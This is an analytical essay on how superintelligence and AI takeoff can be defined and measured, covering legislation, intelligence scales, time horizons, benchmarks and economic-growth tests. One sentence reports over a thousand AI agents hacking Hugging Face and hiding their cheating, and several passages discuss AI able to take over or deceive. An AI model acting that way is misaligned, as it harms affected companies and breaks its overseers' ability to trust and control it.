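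The other camp thinks that trying to reserve "superintelligence" for the extreme case is a waste of effort. Researchers increasingly need to discuss AI that is somewhat superhuman in some respects, and they will call it superintelligence whatever specialists prefer. This camp would rather give the extreme case a clumsier name that nobody will want to use for weaker systems. One proposal is "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that it could outthink any attempt to control it.

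If "superintelligence" covers both an AI slightly better than the best human experts and an AI that could outwit everyone at once, a claim that superintelligence can be controlled may be plausible for the weaker AI but absurd for the stronger one. People might be able to get useful work out of the weaker AI while monitoring it closely and restricting what it can do. Few would expect the same precautions to work on the stronger one.

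But neither bar marks the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Whether an AI could overpower people depends on their defences as well as its intelligence, and humanity never applies all of its intelligence to a single opponent. A system well below humanity's combined ability might defeat whatever part of humanity organised in time. A system with modest superhuman abilities might also build a much stronger successor. Many AIs that would each be harmless alone could together be a serious threat, so their combined ability matters more than that of any one of them. For these reasons, some people prefer to ask directly whether an AI is capable of taking over, rather than compare it with human intelligence.

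### A definition for a criminal law

A law needs a more exact definition than a book does, because people may go to prison for breaking it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system qualifies as superintelligent under the bill if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

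The sponsors had described their target differently earlier that month. Senator Sanders spoke of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A press release from his office referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", while his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. A ban based on the last description would cover an AI with the abilities of an ordinary person, but a ban based on the first would not.

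The introduced bill's comparison with people also sets a low bar, because it requires no particular margin and "most" domains is much weaker than "virtually all". A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could reasonably disagree about what "human" performance means. If it means the performance of a median person, the bill would ban a system only slightly better than what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, but if it means the performance of the best expert in each field, the same words describe something close to Patel's superintelligence.

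The second half of the definition is about what a system could do to the world. That is much closer to what worries the sponsors, but nobody can safely test it directly. Investigators would have to infer it from other abilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, and make assumptions about how well people would defend themselves.

The bill partly avoids these difficulties by also banning any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity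 to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including for internal use.

An evaluator can investigate traits like these without deciding how intelligent a system is overall. But several of them need a threshold, and the reported wording doesn't give one. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone in a bluffing game, and an AI agent that edits its own instructions is arguably modifying its own functions. Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and Axios reports that those agents also tried to hide their cheating.

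Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that the precursor rule would outlaw AI that the leading companies are already developing. It cites the sponsors' own press release, which warned that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Lawyers could debate whether doubling the rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Reason seems right about how much the wording covers, but whether that is a flaw depends on what the sponsors want. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but he also promoted the precursor ban, and people who think current models are already too dangerous may be content to prohibit them.

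Either way, the precursor rule leaves superintelligence undefined. It mostly replaces a threshold that may be years away with one that AI may already have crossed. Applying the phrase "could lead to" also requires knowing which abilities lead to superintelligence, and people disagree about that.

The proposal's most exact threshold is for a separate pause on advanced AI. Stan reports that the official summary applies the pause to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which a company can count. Davidson estimates that GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25, so the pause would cover systems on the scale of a model from 2023. But the threshold measures only the computation used in training, and a system's abilities also depend on the quality of its algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At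 that rate, if a model needed 10^25 operations one year, a model with the same performance would need only about a ninth as many two years later and would not fall under the pause.

Compared with the other definitions, the bill's fixes the least about the people whom AI has to beat.

| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Tasks | Date fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "Humans" | "Greatly exceeds" | Virtually all domains of interest | None |
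| MIRI | "Humans" | "Substantially surpasses" | All capacities | None |
| Metaculus | The best humans in each field | None, a match is enough | Any task people could do in 2021 | 2021, at least for the tasks |
| Sanders–Casar bill, first part | Human cognitive performance | Any | Most domains or tasks | None |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks and domains | 2010 technology |

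### When a rough line is enough

One reply is that the exact line hardly matters, because AI will not stay near it. MIRI expects strong AI systems to "fall well outside the human capability range". In the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. The program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any person in three days. MIRI also points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power may only require connecting ten times as many chips. On this view, human ability is a narrow range with no special significance for machines, and if AI passes through it quickly and keeps improving, people won't need a precise definition to recognize that AI has surpassed them.

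Genewein and colleagues think of intelligence as a continuum, following the Legg–Hutter measure, which scores an agent by its average performance across all computable tasks. Any precise threshold on a continuum would be somewhat arbitrary, so they require only that AGI and superintelligence be far apart.

This reply works for many purposes. Someone can ask whether superintelligence is possible, which technical routes might lead to it, or how a government should prepare for it, without knowing exactly where it begins. The answers would be much the same whether the threshold was ten thousand experts or fifty thousand. People planning safety measures can also use a rough threshold if they take its lowest plausible value and aim to be ready before AI reaches it, though they may then prepare too early.

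The reply is weaker when people need a date. Go is one game with an undisputed winner, but general ability is a collection of many skills, and AI may cross the human range in them at different times. If AI takes a year to cross the human range in each skill, but starts on the first skill in 2020 and the last in 2040, the whole transition takes 21 years. MIRI itself expects weaker systems to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. During the transition, people using different definitions could disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived, and a large gap between AI and people at the end would not show when the transition had finished.

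For takeoff speed, this makes the reply partly circular. A vague endpoint does little harm if AI moves quickly from the lowest reading of "superintelligence" to the highest, but people are trying to find out how quickly AI moves. Suppose human-level AI arrives in January 2030. If AI matches the best experts in every field in January 2031 and surpasses humanity combined in July 2031, takeoff lasts either 12 or 18 months, and most people could accept the difference. If it doesn't surpass humanity combined until January 2051, takeoff lasts either one year or 21, so whether it was fast or slow depends on the definition.

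Forecasting questions and criminal laws need an exact threshold for superintelligence even if takeoff is quick. A difference of a few weeks may change how a question with a closing date resolves, and a company under the Sanders–Casar bill would have to know before training a system whether the result would be legal. Legislators often use vague standards, such as "reasonable care", and leave courts to work out what they mean over many cases, but this takes time and past mistakes to learn from. If the bill's sponsors are right about the danger, courts may not be able to do this for superintelligence, because the first mistake could be disastrous enough to prevent any later cases.

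## Measuring intelligence above the human level

"Greatly exceeds" would be easy to apply if intelligence had a unit, as temperature does, because someone could then define superintelligence as anything above a chosen number. Researchers have proposed several scales that might make this possible, from a formula covering every possible task to indices built from ordinary test scores.

### A formula for intelligence

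The most general scale is the Legg–Hutter measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
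- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
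- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one.
- Υ, the total, is the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we don't consider that answer clever. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to base intelligence on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

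Suppose there are only three environments, whose programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each environment scores 0.525. A specialist that earns a perfect 1 in the most complex environment and 0.1 in the other two scores only 0.2. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue excelled in one fairly complex environment but was useless elsewhere.

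The formula gives each agent a single number, so in principle it ranks all agents. But nobody can calculate that number, because no program can compute K for every environment. A real test could cover only a finite sample of environments. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition rather than a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

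The order also depends on which computer runs the programs. Switching computers changes the length of each environment's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable computers. But each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight. In the toy example, if the specialist's best environment had the shortest program on another computer, its weight would be 1/2 and the other two weights would be 1/4 and 1/8. The specialist would then score 0.5375 and overtake the generalist.

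Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. The machines in their proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should consider them unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify a natural one.

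Even with the machine fixed, the formula doesn't show where superintelligence begins. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do much better than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Even if we knew the human score, someone would still have to choose the point between it and AIXI's score where superintelligence begins.

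A superintelligence that surpassed people mainly at very complicated tasks might also get almost the same score as they do. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones at or below that level. A 100-bit environment has a weight of about 10^(−30) in the score.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say they don't use the score literally. They suggest that someone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the measure more relevant to people, but somebody would have to decide which tasks qualify and how much each counts.

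### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a formula:

superintelligence = best + 2 × (best − median)

This is more definite than "greatly exceeds", because researchers can measure both human levels. But the answer depends on what they count. Suppose the median professional needs eight hours for a task and the best one needs two.

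| What you count | Median | Best | Superintelligence | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per task | 8 | 2 | 2 − 2 × 6 = −10 | −10 hours |
| Tasks per hour | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 2 × 0.375 = 1.25 | 48 minutes |
| Ratio of speeds | 1 | 4 | 4 × 4² = 64 | 7.5 minutes |

How fast a superintelligence has to be depends on how we measure the gap between people. If the median person does a task in eight hours and the best person does it in two, a superintelligence might be required to beat the best person by twice as much as the best person beats the median. If we count hours saved, the best person saves six, so a superintelligence has to save twelve more, which is impossible on a task the best person finishes in two. If we count tasks per hour, it has to finish in 48 minutes. If we use ratios, the best person is four times as fast as the median, so a superintelligence has to be four times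 four, or 16, times as fast as the best person and finish in 7.5 minutes.

Accuracy causes the same problem. If the median doctor is right 90% of the time and the best is right 98% of the time, a superintelligence that leads the best doctor by twice that gap has to be right 114% of the time. We can avoid this by comparing error rates as ratios. The best doctor makes a fifth as many mistakes as the median, so a superintelligence has to make a twenty-fifth (a fifth of a fifth) as many as the best, or one mistake in 1,250 cases.

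The project's footnotes specify the scale, which is not one of those in the table. An AI's score is the number of standard deviations it is above the median person. To find this number, you work out the AI's percentile among people and then look up how many standard deviations that percentile corresponds to on a normal, bell-shaped curve. A superintelligence is three times as many standard deviations above the median as the best human. This fixes the main problem, because people finish in the same order whether you count hours or ratios, so their percentiles are the same. In the example above, the answer is 7.5 minutes if the logarithms of people's times follow a normal curve.

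An AI that is better than everyone is beyond the range of any ranking of real people, so the project imagines sampling people without limit, for example from parallel Earths. Suppose the best human at some task is one in a thousand, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence would have to be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level only one person in 10^20 would reach. With eight billion people per Earth, you would have to search more than ten billion Earths to expect to find one such person.

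If the best human is one in a million instead, the superintelligence has to be at a level that one person in about 5 × 10^45 would reach. The bar could therefore be much higher for a popular profession than for an obscure one. The project deals with this by redefining the "median professional" as the median of everyone who took the SAT, if they had all been professionally trained for the task.

Unlike the simple formula, this definition is coherent, but nobody has data on people that far from the median. Some human abilities also have physical limits. No number of Earths would include someone who could multiply two ten-digit numbers in a millionth of a second, so a calculator is infinitely many standard deviations above the median of this population. At any task like this, an AI only slightly beyond the human limit meets the definition, however large a margin it was meant to require.

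The project also describes a superintelligence as able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, at a level that far above the best human, if it were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The 95% figure specifies what "virtually all" means. But to apply this description, someone would have to judge whether an AI's legal advice was nine standard deviations above the median lawyer's or only six, and no lawyer has seen advice at either level.

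### Time horizons

The *time horizon* is a measure of AI ability already in use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. That figure is how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

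A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can finish, in hours of human work. This unit is easy to understand and has no obvious upper limit. But an AI could finish very long tasks without doing them any better than a person would, so a long time horizon is not enough to show superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who use time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding, think "this AI has a horizon of one month" naturally means that you should use the AI for coding tasks that take people much less than a month and hire a person for tasks that take much more. By that definition, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Time horizons would therefore stop distinguishing between more and less capable AIs at about the point where measuring superintelligence should begin.

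Even the time horizon needed to fully automate coding is unclear. In December 2025 one of the forecasters asked whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. The project now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

Equal steps along the time-horizon scale don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a tenfold increase can mean a small improvement or a large one, "a thousand times the human horizon" would not clearly define superintelligence, even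 if there were a human horizon to multiply.

The measurements also become less reliable as AI improves. In May 2026 METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Results near this limit also depend more on how researchers analyse them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

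Longer tasks help, and METR added some in November 2026. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. One reason is that timing people on a year-long task requires paying for a year of work per attempt, so researchers often estimate the times of long tasks instead. A task that no person can do has no human time, so the scale cannot include the tasks that would show most clearly that an AI was superhuman.

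### Indices and saturated tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score for each model. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of method "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound way to extrapolate capabilities.

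An index like this is useful for measuring how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites it for the finding that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. But the numbers on the scale are arbitrary, and adding 50 to every score wouldn't change any comparison between models. Giving people the same tests would mark a human level, but nothing would happen 20 or 200 points above it to show that superintelligence had begun.

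Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive requires both a rate of progress and a definition of superintelligence, and an index can measure only the rate. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That forecast is alarming under almost any definition, but its timing depends on which one the forecaster chooses.

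An index also depends on its benchmarks, which become less useful as AI systems improve. Once two systems answer every question correctly, the test can't show which is better or by how much. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's suite. Harder questions postpone the problem, but if people write the questions and answers, a perfect score only shows that the AI can match what those people know.

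### Grading work that is better than ours

To find out whether an AI is far better than people at open-ended work, someone has to judge the work. In one such task from METR's update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

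Tests graded by human experts work while AI is weaker than the graders, since an experienced researcher can recognise a useless evaluation. They would work less well for an AI that was much better than the graders. Suppose an AI judged philosophical arguments more wisely than any philosopher. If philosophers supplied the correct grades, the AI would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. An AI would score highest by agreeing with them completely, so one with only human-level judgment could outscore a superhuman one.

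People can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. Many readers can tell a great novel from a good one without being able to write either. This lets graders judge work some way above their own level, though probably only up to a point. If two AI systems proposed different plans for preventing a war, and both plans relied on considerations that no diplomat understood, the diplomats would probably prefer the more persuasive plan. They could ask a third AI to decide, but they would first need some reason to trust its judgment.

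### Describing superintelligence by its feats

Cotra argues that it is hard to explain how "super" an intelligence is without specifying what feats it could achieve in the real world. She says people on the fast-takeoff side expect AI, within months or even days, to achieve feats such as uploading human brains and building spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. These examples tell a reader roughly what sort of AI she means, which the reader could not learn from hearing that an AI is 14 standard deviations above the median or scores 400 on an index.

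Games seem to be a counterexample, because skill at them can be measured above the human level without a superior judge or achievements outside the game. In chess, the rules determine who wins, so people can tell that a program is stronger than the world champion without understanding its moves. Elo ratings also measure how much stronger it is. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%. The scale continues above the human level for as long as programs can beat other programs.

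But ratings are only comparable within one game. An 800-point lead in chess doesn't represent the same amount of intelligence as an 800-point lead in Go. To combine ratings from thousands of games into a single measure of general ability, someone would have to decide how much each game counts, which is the problem the weights in the Legg–Hutter formula are meant to solve.

Formal proofs are a harder test for Cotra's argument, because mathematics is much broader than a game. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step mechanically, so even if an AI proved theorems far beyond human ability, mathematicians could be confident in the proofs, provided they had checked that the formal statements meant what they intended. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean.

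The checker can't show how difficult a theorem was. Mathematicians usually judge difficulty by how many good people have tried and failed, which works for problems near the limit of human ability. But if an AI proved two theorems that people would never have managed to prove, human failures wouldn't show which was harder. The length of the proofs wouldn't show it either, because a long proof can be routine. The best description of the AI's ability would be a list of what it had proved. That is a list of feats, so Cotra seems to be mostly right, except that the feats don't have to take place in the physical world.

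Checkable tasks may also make AI look more capable overall than it is. Developers can train a system by trial and error more easily when a computer can mark the answers, which is partly why AI has improved so much at coding and mathematics. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far these gains carry over to other work. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. An AI could therefore prove theorems far better than any mathematician and still be worse than an ordinary manager at deciding what a company should do next.

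Feats in the physical world avoid some of this difficulty, because people can check the result without following the reasoning. An engineer can confirm that a battery holds twice as much charge as the old one without understanding why. But somebody has to build the battery. A feat therefore depends on laboratories, factories and money as well as intelligence, and it may come long after the AI was first capable of it.

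## World output as a measure of takeoff

Measuring takeoff by the growth of world output avoids defining superintelligence by individual feats. In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without the earlier one. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

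World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. If it grows at a constant rate g and doubles in T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, which gives these rates:

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, roughly the recent rate |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The two futures below are invented, and differ only in years 2 and 3.

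| Year | Growth in future A | Growth in future B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Takeoff is slow in future A by Christiano's definition because output grows 2.04-fold over the first four years, and fast in future B because output grows only 1.75-fold. But even future A goes from ordinary growth to annual doubling within five years, which Bostrom would have called a moderate takeoff. Christiano's definition measures how abruptly growth accelerates rather than how long takeoff lasts.

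The definition doesn't require a threshold for intelligence, so nobody has to decide whether a system is human-level, which people to compare it with or how many tasks it may fail. An AI that excels at law but can't do plumbing raises output by the value of its legal work. The four-year and one-year thresholds are fairly arbitrary too, but two people with the same output figures will agree about whether the economy has crossed them. Davidson's definition, by contrast, requires someone to judge which tasks AI could automate.

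Christiano reasoned that incredibly powerful AI would have many consequences, and that much faster economic growth was a simple one to watch. He thought it would be a good indicator of the others, including large military advantages.

### Why a "slow" takeoff could bring upheaval sooner

Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He thinks someone will build AI that can make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year before anyone builds AI that can make it grow by 100% a year, and that the gap will probably be years rather than months or decades. He argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

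Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees are biologically close to us but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so an AI slightly short of human generality might also be nearly useless. He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

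If he is right, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. "Slow" takeoff would then bring upheaval earlier than "fast" takeoff would. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers will take "slow" to mean a longer wait.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects that people who expect slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. In a slow takeoff, these effects come earlier relative to superintelligence, but they can still be further from today because superintelligence itself may come much later.

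### If output never doubles in a year

The one-year doubling in Christiano's test may never happen. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett calls this "no takeoff", meaning that AI arrives but world growth never becomes very high, perhaps never exceeding 30% in a year. Someone could expect no takeoff in this sense and still expect superintelligence. Barnett mentions the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff, and points out that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet.

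*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review from Epoch AI, defines explosive growth as about ten times the rate typical of today's frontier economies. That would be 20% or 30% a year, far too slow for output to double in one year. The review considers several reasons why growth might not reach even that rate. Tasks that AI can't do might hold up the rest, regulators might restrict automation, and people might prefer things made by other people.

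Adding "no takeoff" as an outcome leaves a gap. An economy that grew by 60% a year for a decade would become 110 times as large without ever doubling within a year. Christiano's main test can't classify this growth, and calling it "no takeoff" would be absurd. His version with eight-year and two-year doublings can classify it, so a forecaster who wants to cover every case has to say which pair of doublings counts.

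Economists can also calculate output under different assumptions about AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that lets users choose, for example, how much computing power full automation requires, and then simulates the path of GWP. Output depends on four things:

Y = A × N^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

- Y is gross world product.
- A is general productivity.
- N is the combined labour of people and AI.
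- K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines.
- F is anything that nobody can make more of, such as land.
- α and μ set how much capital and land matter.

To calculate N, the model raises the amount of work done on each task to a power ρ, averages the results, and raises the average to the power 1/ρ. A low ρ means more work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. Suppose ρ is −1, and AI does half of all tasks while people do the other half as before. If AI does ten times as much work on its half as people used to, N rises 1.8-fold. If it does 10,000 times as much, N rises only 2-fold, because the unchanged amount of human work limits N. Once AI can do every task, this limit disappears, and 10,000 times as much work on each task makes N 10,000 times as large.

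A user can apply Christiano's test to the simulated path of output and see which assumptions make takeoff slow. The result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. *GATE* holds A constant, so AI can improve chips and AI software but can't speed up research in medicine or materials. Epoch concedes that this might make its growth estimates much too conservative. Another assumption biases the estimates upward. The model has a planner who invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real companies invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research. Users can allow for this with an optional setting that reduces the returns to research.

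### Fast takeoffs in the historical record

Because Christiano's pattern can apply at any scale, researchers can look for exceptions to it in the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) used estimates of GWP from Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. At each date, the researchers calculated how many years output had taken to double. If it had taken n years, they checked whether an earlier doubling, lasting 4n years or less, had finished before that one began. If none had, the n-year doubling was a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard.

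They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, and there is no record of it doubling in 24,000 years or less before that. This seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC. Output then doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff.

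The 300 years after 1300 nearly made the list. World output doubled in that time, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, which ruled the period out. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth after 1300 was probably recovery.

The data are thin, especially for the older of the two cases. To judge whether world output might have doubled in the 24,000 years before 10,000 BC, AI Impacts noted that output had recently taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that rate, the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken 45,000 years. Nobody kept accounts at the time, and estimates thousands of years apart could easily miss a shorter doubling. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

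The absence of later exceptions is probably some evidence against a third, but we can't estimate how likely one is from two cases in prehistory. Those two were also fast only compared with what came before. Someone living through a 1,000-year doubling would not have noticed it, whereas a one-year doubling would leave governments very little time to respond.

### Growth that stays ordinary until a catastrophe

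Yudkowsky thinks output might give no warning. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

One of his reasons is that regulation and slow institutions already limit much of the economy more than technology does. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Similarly, if a company developed AI good enough to drive a car anywhere, the same technology might end the world before regulators approved the car.

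He also expects the decisive system to cross a threshold. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows if each leads to 1.001. Similarly, an AI slightly too weak to keep improving itself might have little effect on the world, while its successor might have an enormous one. The successor might come from an unusual project outside the main industry, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, so heavy investment elsewhere wouldn't guarantee a gradual approach.

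Yudkowsky endorsed a list of things that must all happen for a four-year doubling to come first. Someone has to build AI that can transform the economy but doesn't lead to superintelligence within four years, businesses have to use it widely, and regulators have to let them. He thinks this combination is unlikely.

Christiano replied that years before a system could improve itself drastically in a day, another should be able to do so in a month, and that earlier system would be the one that transformed the world. He also doubted that regulation could hold back the whole economy, since AI could help to make factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and every country would have to refuse that help. If AI could suddenly end the world, he argued, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly, and he didn't expect that either. But he granted that a sudden takeoff was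 very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would settle the question. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a recession, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Such a bet was impractical because Yudkowsky could win only after the world had ended.

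Christiano's definition has the same asymmetry. Once output has doubled in four years without doubling in one, observers can tell that if it later doubles in one year, the takeoff will count as slow. But they can't confirm a fast takeoff until output has doubled in a year. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the statistics would look just like Barnett's "no takeoff" until the last day.

### How to add up an economy

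Output is also harder to measure than it seems. Statisticians use prices to combine steel, haircuts and software into one number, and AI may change some prices far more than others.

Suppose people buy a fixed basket of goods for $100, and AI makes half of it 10 times cheaper. The basket now costs $50 + $5 = $55, so each dollar buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs about $50, and each dollar buys only 2 times as much. The second change might transform the world, but the two have almost the same effect on a price index based on this basket, because the unchanged half makes up most of the cost in both cases.

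Valuing everything at old prices causes the opposite problem. Jess Riedel, replying to an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, gave the example of transistors, which might have cost $1,000 each in 1949. The world now makes almost a sextillion (10^21) a year. At the 1949 price they would be worth about 10^24 dollars, or ten billion times world output.

Many statistical agencies now use chained indices, which update their weights as the economy changes. Growth in a chained index is the average growth in the quantities of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending at the time (Trammell 2025, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*). The United States adopted this method in the 1990s. According to a 1995 article quoted in the discussion of John Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, computer prices had fallen so far that the old method's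 results depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of base year.

Chaining can distinguish the two cases above. If prices fall gradually and people keep spending half their money on the cheaper goods, they end up buying 10 times as many in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second. Because these goods have a weight of one half, output rises by the square root of these numbers, which is 3.2-fold and 100-fold respectively.

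But people may not keep spending half their money on goods that have become almost free. If that share falls to 1%, doubling the quantity of those goods adds only one percentage point to growth. Wentworth concludes that a smooth curve of real output is weak evidence about whether technology is progressing smoothly, because the calculation gives more and more weight to the goods that technology has not yet revolutionised.

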